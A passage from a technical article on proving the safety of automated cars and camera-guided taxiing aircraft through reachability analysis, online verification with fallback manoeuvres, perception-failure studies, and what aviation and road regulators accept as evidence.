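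Leaving out a traffic rule only enlarges the predicted area, so the check stays sound. Adding a rule shrinks the area, but the proof then depends on other people obeying that rule. The method guarantees "legal safety", meaning that the car does not cause a collision. It does not rule out another driver hitting the car from behind in a traffic jam.

Althoff and Dolan applied this to the Pittsburgh manoeuvre by adding a virtual obstacle in the car's lane and two virtual vehicles in the oncoming lane. They set the speed limit at 7 m/s and assumed the other vehicles might exceed it by 20 percent. When the second oncoming vehicle started 110 to 120 m away, the software verified the plan to pull out around the obstacle. When it started 85 to 95 m away, the software rejected the plan, and the car kept to its earlier plan of stopping behind the obstacle.

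### When someone breaks the rules

When the sensors detect that a road user has broken a rule, the software stops assuming that they will obey it. For example, if a pedestrian crosses where there is no crossing, the software no longer limits their predicted positions to the pavement. In a third version of the Pittsburgh test, the second oncoming vehicle started far enough away but left its side of the road after 5.9 seconds. The software then calculated that this vehicle could reach much of the automated car's lane, and it verified a plan to stop the car before the vehicle could arrive.

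The car had enough time in that test. If the other vehicle had swerved when the two were 15 m apart and closing at about 15 m/s, they would have met after one second, about as long as the car needs to stop from 7.5 m/s. Stopping would not have prevented the other vehicle from hitting it. Pek and Althoff see it as an advantage that after such a collision, one could show that someone else had broken the rules, though this would not protect the passengers.

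They also criticise Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a well-known alternative that prescribes safe distances and braking responses. RSS assumes that other road users follow common-sense rules, which they may not do. Their own method makes a similar assumption, but it states the rules formally and stops assuming compliance from road users who break them.

### Keeping a way out

The software doesn't have to prove the car's whole plan safe against the worst case. In Pek and Althoff's method, an ordinary planner chooses the intended path by considering only what other road users will most likely do. The software then looks for the time-to-react, the last moment on that path when the car could still escape whatever the others legally do. The car may follow the path up to that moment. From there, the software attaches a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving into a free lane, that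 is safe against all legal behaviour.

The car usually does not carry out the fallback. By the time it would have to begin, the sensors have new readings, some movements that other road users could have made are no longer possible, and the software has verified a new path with a later fallback. If the software does not verify a new path in time, the car carries out the fallback it already has. A planned lane change is therefore acceptable as long as the car can still return to its own lane, even if the change would not be safe against everything another driver might do in the next five seconds.

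Each fallback must also end in what Pek and Althoff call an invariably safe set, from which the car can stay free of collisions indefinitely. One example is standing still in an area suitable for stopping. Stopping in the middle of an intersection would not be enough, even if the car has not yet collided with anything.

To compute fallbacks quickly, they treat motion along the road and motion across it as two separate problems. Both are convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally optimal. When steering and braking depend strongly on each other, this separation can produce paths that the car cannot drive, so they restrict the fallbacks to simple evasive manoeuvres.

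### Tests on a BMW and in recorded traffic

*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) reports 127 drives with a BMW 7-series. In some of them, the planner produced random paths, and the verification software had to keep the car safe anyway. The other vehicles and pedestrians in these tests were simulated.

In one test, a simulated pedestrian walked into the car's lane at 1.5 m/s while the car was accelerating towards 13.9 m/s. Pek timed the pedestrian's entry so that braking alone would not avoid a collision. The car swerved into the next lane at 12.2 m/s and then braked to a stop. Its sideways acceleration reached 4.8 m/s², the highest in any of the drives.

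Trying the method among many real road users would have been too dangerous, so Pek recorded three scenes in Munich and ran the software on the recordings. The scenes represent the situations that cause most urban accidents. The software used a program called SPOT to predict what the other road users could legally do. SPOT does set-based occupancy prediction much as described above, and also applies further rules, such as the duty to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front.

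In the first scene, the car had to turn left across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane. From 2.4 to 5.4 seconds, the software could not rule out a collision with an oncoming vehicle, because the car would have had to wait for a cyclist first. The fallback was to stop at the intersection. As soon as the cyclist had passed, the software verified the turn, and the car completed it ahead of the oncoming traffic.

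In the second scene, the car planned to move in front of a vehicle approaching from behind in the left lane. If that vehicle had sped up to the legal limit, the lane change would have ended in a collision. The fallback was to return to the right lane, where the vehicle behind had to keep its distance. The software verified the complete lane change within 0.6 seconds, so the car never used a fallback.

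The third scene tests the assumption about traffic rules most directly. A pedestrian looking at his phone walked along the pavement, then suddenly crossed the road. The software prevented a collision with a fallback that slowed the car. However, Pek had removed the rule against crossing for this pedestrian before the pedestrian left the pavement. Pek suggests that a separate prediction module could make this decision. The car's safety would then depend on that module recognising inattentive pedestrians, which the reachability proof does not cover.

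Pek repeated the first and third scenes with three different planners to find out how much the planner matters. One ignored all other road users. At the intersection, it drove so aggressively that the fallbacks had to brake at up to 6 m/s², but the car still waited, standing still for less than 2 seconds, and then turned safely. In the pedestrian scene, the car kept switching between the planner's path and the fallback. Its average speed was 6.36 m/s, compared with 6.09 m/s for a planner that took the pedestrian into account, so in this case the interventions did not make it slower.

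An engineer would also want to know how many interventions are unnecessary. Pek measures this by the false discovery rate,

FP/(FP + TP),

where FP is the number of fallbacks carried out in safe situations and TP the number carried out in unsafe ones. From further tests in recorded traffic, Pek concludes that the method does not make the car overly cautious.

The recordings are useful evidence that worst-case prediction does not bring a car to a halt in a city. They are weaker evidence of safety on the road, since people in a recording can't react to the automated car. Three scenes are also very few. Pek's list of further work includes making sure that the car can drive its fallbacks despite disturbances, so a complete system would still need the kind of tracking analysis that Althoff and Dolan performed.

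### Learned planners

This check examines only the planned path, so it works the same way whether a formula or a neural network produced that path. Pek also combined it with machine learning, including reinforcement learning, and reports that the car carried out only verified paths. A learned planner is unlikely to be worse than one that ignores all traffic. The fallbacks will interrupt a poor planner more often, which affects comfort and speed but not the proof.

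Newer planners learn from examples to generate whole paths, often using images or written instructions as input. They include diffusion models, which gradually turn random noise into a path, and vision-language models. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) note in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* that such planners often have millions of parameters, while tools that verify neural networks in a closed loop can handle only a few hundred units. The planners may also generate paths that the vehicle cannot follow.

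Nath and colleagues therefore check whether the vehicle can safely follow a path the planner has generated, rather than verifying the planner itself. They train a second, much smaller network, with at most 100 units, to follow such paths. At each time step, this network receives the differences between the vehicle's state and the next few points of the path. Since the path is fixed, the closed loop contains only the small network and the vehicle model. The software unrolls the loop over all time steps and uses CROWN's linear bounds to compute a box of reachable states at each step. If every box is safe and the last lies inside the goal, the vehicle can follow the path safely from every allowed starting state under every allowed disturbance.

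They do this in advance for many generated paths and store the ones that pass. During operation, the vehicle chooses from this library, imitating the original planner as closely as safety allows. For example, if the planner passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the library can keep both options. Nath and colleagues report that the method improved safety for several kinds of planner, both in simulations of ground robots and quadcopters and on a small wheeled robot.

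The software certifies the paths before the vehicle sets off, which works for obstacles whose positions are known but not for the traffic an automated car would meet. The proof also assumes that the small network receives the true state, so it does not cover measurement error. In principle, an engineer could account for measurement error by widening the network's inputs, and for traffic by comparing the boxes during the drive with the areas other road users are predicted to occupy. The software would have to repeat that comparison for each new traffic situation.

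### Objects that the car does not detect

Every method in this section starts from a list of detected road users. A bound on position error enlarges the area around each listed object, but it cannot add a missing one. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, the check will approve a plan that hits that person. Althoff and Dolan require the sensors to detect everyone relevant to safety, and Pek and Althoff assume that the sensors detect obstacles as soon as they enter the field of view.

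In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied how often conditions such as fog and partly hidden objects undermine this assumption for stop signs. They gave camera images to five object-detection networks and averaged the networks' confidence that a stop sign was present. The average had to reach 0.75 while the car could still stop in time, and then stay at least that high. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), with a reaction time of one second, the car needs about 26 m to stop on a dry road and about 51 m on a wet one.

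The researchers ran 972 simulated approaches with different weather and obstructions, then 1,056 with more extreme conditions. In many of them, the networks recognised the sign early enough. Among the weather conditions, fog and a low sun caused the most trouble. The table lists some of the failures they describe in detail, along with a real drive at 25 mph. The last column assumes the car starts reacting only when the networks reliably recognise the sign.

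| Approach | Distance needed to stop (m) | Distance at which recognition became reliable (m) | Distance the car would stop past the sign (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, clear weather, ambulance hiding part of the sign | 25.6 | 13.6 | 12 |
| Simulated, rainy night, same ambulance | 25.6 | 12.6 | 13 |
| Simulated, clear weather, altered sign | 25.6 | 8 | 18 |
| Real, person hiding part of the sign | 19.8 | 13 | 7 |

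The car could not make up these distances by braking harder, because the formula already assumes braking at about 7.2 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. The result for the rainy night is too optimistic, since Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road stopping distance in every simulation.

In the real drive at 25 mph, all five networks put the probability of a sign near zero until the car was within 19 m of it. A vote among them would not have helped, and their agreement could have been mistaken for confidence. In another real drive at 10 mph, the networks recognised the sign from about 28 m, but at 10 m their average confidence suddenly fell from 0.85 to 0.15. It recovered at about 7 m, just before the car had to begin its stop.

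A brief loss like this is a particular problem for online verification because the software can approve a new plan that ignores the lost object, even though the car may already have a verified plan to stop. Keeping lost objects in the prediction for a second or two would reduce this risk, but it would not help with objects the software has never detected.

These results do not show how often a production car would miss a stop sign. The networks were trained on a general collection of photographs, not driving data, and they used only the camera, although the test car also had lidar and radar. The two real drives, with a human in control, confirm only that the same kinds of failure occur outside the simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues' tests on the Volkswagen Passat also showed that not every perception failure leads to dangerous driving.

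An engineer can include late detection in the proof by assuming a minimum distance at which the software recognises every object. The car must then be able to stop within that distance. With a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², a detection distance of 13 m limits the car to 10.4 m/s, or about 38 km/h.

As with the conformal bounds on perception error, the engineer could take this distance from the worst of 19 comparable recorded approaches, and it would hold with 95 percent probability. But if the software misses the object completely in even one of the 19, the shortest distance is zero and no speed is safe. With 199 recordings, the engineer could disregard the nine worst, but that would allow the car to detect one pedestrian in twenty too late.

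## What regulators and standards accept as evidence

To get a vehicle or aircraft system approved, a developer usually has to give the regulator a safety argument, also called a safety case or assurance case. The argument breaks a claim about the real system into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. A reachability proof can support the smaller claim that the system is safe if certain assumptions hold, but the developer needs other evidence for the assumptions themselves.

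### A safety argument for a taxiing aircraft

Suppose a developer claims that a camera-guided aircraft will stay within 10 m of the centreline during any 20-second run on one runway, in daylight and dry weather. The argument could have these parts:

| What has to be true | Possible evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The failure set covers every relevant hazard | Hazard analysis | A parked vehicle on the centreline |
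| The calculation is correct | The computed reachable set, with a bound on numerical error | A grid that is too coarse |
| The aircraft moves as the model predicts | Recorded runs that stay inside the model's reachable sets | A crosswind missing from the recordings |
| Camera errors stay within their bounds | Errors from whole runs, measured with a second position sensor | Rare errors that the recordings missed |
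| The aircraft taxis only in the stated conditions | Operating rules and a monitor that detects fog or rain | Light fog that the monitor misses |
| The installed software matches the analysed version | A comparison of the two versions' outputs | Rounding of the network's weights |

The weakest evidence limits the whole safety argument. Suppose the camera errors exceed their bounds in at most 2 percent of runs, the aircraft moves in ways the model doesn't cover in at most 1 percent, and the assumed conditions don't hold in at most 0.5 percent. If everything else holds, the aircraft could leave the runway in up to 3.5 percent of runs. A more precise calculation would lower this figure only if it let the developer prove safety under wider bounds.

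To show with 95 percent confidence that camera errors exceed their bounds in fewer than one run in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 independent runs without a violation, or nearly 1,700 hours of taxiing.

The proof takes as many runs as testing the complete aircraft to the same standard, so it does not save any data at first. If the developer later changes a steering gain, they can repeat the calculation with the recorded camera errors instead of repeating every run, as long as the new gain does not take the aircraft to places where the camera performs worse.

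### EASA's guidance

In a concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out the objectives it expects to ask developers to meet. It describes them as a first usable set, not definitive guidance, but developers can use them until formal rules exist.

Two of the objectives cover noise and disturbance. The developer should verify that a trained network is stable under expected changes in its input, such as sensor noise, across all the conditions it was designed for. They should also verify that it is robust in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog for a camera. The stability check should use perturbations of a realistic size, so the developer needs much the same data as for an error bound.

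EASA expects evidence for both objectives to come mainly from test cases with normal and extreme inputs. For robustness, the test cases also include inputs from outside the intended conditions and inputs chosen to mislead the network. EASA calls formal methods (mathematical proof techniques, including reachability analysis) "promising" for robustness, but says they appear to be limited to local evaluations in current research. It suggests using them to find misleading inputs, which the developer can add to the training data. None of these objectives mentions reachability analysis.

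EASA gives formal methods a larger role after training, when engineers convert the network to run on an aircraft computer. The developer has to verify that the conversion has not harmed the network's required properties, and EASA expects this to require specific methods, such as formal ones. In the taxiing example, suppose a formal comparison shows that the conversion changes the position estimate by at most 5 cm. The developer can add 5 cm to the camera's error bound and repeat the reachability calculation. If they recorded the camera errors with the converted network, the bound already includes this change.

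These objectives apply only to the network's output. EASA considers that established aviation methods cover verifying the network once it is part of the complete system. A closed-loop reachability proof could support that step.

Newer EASA documents extend this framework. EASA (2026) lists robustness testing among the evidence for AI assurance. EASA published its first rule proposal on the subject, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Its page for the proposal describes it as a set of detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal will link these general specifications to existing aviation rules. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the second proposal was due in 2026.

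EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate without a human present, which would include an aircraft that taxis unsupervised. EASA still labelled this issue "Proposed" in early December 2026.

### The EASA–Collins study

EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace examined formal methods in a joint project called ForMuLA, which reported in April 2023. They concluded that these methods can assess a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of the concept paper's key objectives. According to EASA, the report does not recommend specific methods or tools, and the tools still need to scale to larger networks.

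The demonstration used a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so the study did not test the closed-loop analysis required for a taxiing aircraft.

### The FAA and the joint standard

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that EASA writes general guidance first, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns from individual projects. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance gives principles instead of detailed certification rules. In it, the FAA proposes to start with low-risk functions, use existing methods where they are adequate, and initially approve only networks that stop learning before they enter service.

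The FAA has also told industry that it expects developers to set requirements for certain properties of a trained network, including its expected error, the confidence in that figure, and its sensitivity. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input is perturbed. A network verifier could guarantee a limit on it, but developers can also measure it in tests.

The FAA has approved a means of compliance, an agreed way to show that a system meets the rules, for a Collins network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The evidence consisted of a description of the network, its intended conditions and its training, along with test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, don't list any formal analysis as part of that evidence. Recommending altitudes is also much less critical than steering, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

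Both regulators are taking part in work on ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard being written by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE. In August 2025, their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

The standard's first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment. It will also exclude the most critical functions, those at design assurance levels A and B. The levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The taxiing developer could therefore use the standard only if the hazard assessment put the network at level C or below.

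The committee describes its approach as performance-based and equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds. Measured error rates will therefore probably remain the main evidence, with formal analysis as a supplement. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) is an early example of such analysis, from a project that aims to comply with the standard. It propagates intervals through the network to check that the values in each layer stay within required limits. As in the bearing study, the analysis covers only the network.

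### A collision-avoidance network with a safety net

Researchers have written a full assurance case around formal checks of a collision-avoidance network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes the design behind it. A neural network replaces most of the large ACAS Xu advisory table, and a small table called a safety net stores the entries where the network and the original table might disagree.

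In the original version, researchers divided the possible inputs into 304,000 boxes. For each box, a formal verifier checked whether the network's possible advisories were consistent with the table. Where the verifier could not confirm this, the researchers put the box's table entries into the safety net. During flight, the software checks the safety net first and runs the network only if it finds no entry.

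The assurance case treats the original table as the specification, so the combined system meets every requirement if it always agrees with the table. Where the verifier returns "unknown", the software uses the table, which takes some memory but does not weaken the argument. However, the check covered only cases with both aircraft at fixed speeds and no time left before the loss of vertical separation.

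Christensen and colleagues instead compared the network with the table at every point on a grid, using HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. Their best designs matched at least 97 percent of the table's entries and stored the rest. The network and stored entries together were almost a thousand times smaller than the table for HorizontalCAS and more than ten times smaller for VerticalCAS. Unlike the box method, however, this check does not prove that the network and table agree between grid points. Sensor readings will usually fall between those points, so the developer would also have to justify how the software rounds them.

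Both versions prove that the network agrees with the table, not that it is safe in flight. If the table gives poor advice when a bearing is wrong, a network that copies it perfectly will too, so the argument still needs a closed-loop analysis or extensive simulation of the table itself. Collision avoidance may also be too critical for the first issue of the joint standard, since Christensen and colleagues say that a wrong advisory could be catastrophic.

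### Standards for road vehicles

Road standards also allow for reachability analysis, which is a formal method. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, reports that ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, recommends formal methods for high-risk systems, as do two more general documents, ISO/IEC 24029 and ISO/IEC 5469.

According to Fink and colleagues, these documents recommend writing a safety requirement in three stages. A safety engineer states the requirement in words, a control engineer turns it into a measurable limit, and a specialist writes that limit in a form a verification tool can read. For a car, "do not hit the vehicle ahead" might become "keep a gap of at least 2 m", and then a failure set containing every state with a smaller gap. The team usually has to repeat the process because the first version is often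 ambiguous.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for evaluating autonomous products. It requires a safety case from the developer but does not prescribe a method of analysis, so a reachability proof can be part of the evidence but is not required. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, approval depends on an audit of the manufacturer's safety documentation and on track and road tests. A manufacturer could include a proof in that documentation, but the vehicle would still have to pass the tests.

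### From system requirements to module requirements

A safety argument also has to divide the requirement for the whole vehicle among its parts. In the worst-case analysis of the lane-keeping car, for example, K = 0.5 keeps the car within 0.25 m of the centre only if the camera error is at most 0.15 m. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) derives a probabilistic requirement for modules that output uncertainty estimates.

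They start with a cost that measures how badly the system performs. The system requirement is that the cost exceeds a limit c with a probability below α. They then sort the module's behaviour into classes, for example by how well its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. The requirement becomes

Σ P(cost > c, given class l) × P(class l) < α,

where the sum covers all the classes. The first factor describes how the rest of the system copes with each class, and the developer estimates it from data. The inequality then limits how often the module may fall into the bad classes. The full version also separates different traffic situations.

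For example, suppose the system is allowed to exceed its cost limit in fewer than 5 percent of cases. If it exceeds the limit in 1 percent of cases when the module's confidence is accurate and in 20 percent when it is misleading, the confidence can be misleading in at most about 21 percent of cases. If a better downstream module reduces the 20 percent to 6 percent, that maximum rises to 80 percent.

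Deglurkar and colleagues found this effect in a system that warns pilots about vehicles on the runway before landing. A neural network detects objects in camera images and gives each a confidence score, and a tracker uses the scores to determine whether an object exists. They compared three such trackers on data from 12 landing scenarios recorded with a Boeing aircraft. Two trackers used the average and spread of recent scores, which made them less sensitive to misleading scores than the simplest tracker, which used each score directly, and allowed a looser requirement on the detector.

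The driving case shows that the requirement also depends on how the planned paths are scored. It used 12,452 examples of real traffic from Boston and Singapore. One module predicts the path of the nearest road user, and a planner keeps further away when the prediction is uncertain. High reported uncertainty made the planned paths safer but worse on a broader measure that included progress and lane position. The module could therefore report high uncertainty more often under the safety measure than under the broader one. A second planner, which tended to stay in its lane when uncertain, generally worked best at an uncertainty of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

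This method gives weaker evidence than a reachability proof. The probabilities are estimates from recorded data, and Deglurkar and colleagues leave a full treatment of their sampling error to future work. They also evaluate each decision on its own, not the closed loop. But the method works with large networks and complete driving software, for which closed-loop proofs are not yet practical. A developer could use it to set a target for a perception module, then use reachability analysis on a simpler model to check what happens over time.

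### Managing the uncertainty that remains

Many certification specialists do not expect any analysis to remove all doubt about a learned system. Christensen and colleagues cite a review that found no certification method sufficient at every level of criticality. It found that formal verification, monitoring during operation and limits on the system's design each meet only some of the objectives.

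The proposed remedy is to limit the harm that an undetected error could cause. The joint committee says that stopping at level C guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will also exclude level A and B machine-learning components at first, and it expects extra safety measures where developers cannot fully explain a network's behaviour. EASA also advises authorities to ask how operators will detect worsening performance or changed data after deployment. The taxiing aircraft's operator could keep recording camera errors and stop using the system if the errors exceed the bound more often than the safety argument allows.

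A monitor on board could also stop the aircraft when the position estimated from the camera disagrees with another sensor, but it has to act early enough. Suppose the aircraft is travelling at 5 m/s and pointing 10 degrees away from the centreline, the monitor takes one second to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 1 m/s². The aircraft travels 17.5 m before it stops, which takes it about 3 m further from the centreline. The monitor therefore has to detect the error while the aircraft is still within 7 m of the centreline. That limit comes from a small reachability calculation that depends on the braking rate and the reaction time, so the developer needs evidence for those as well.
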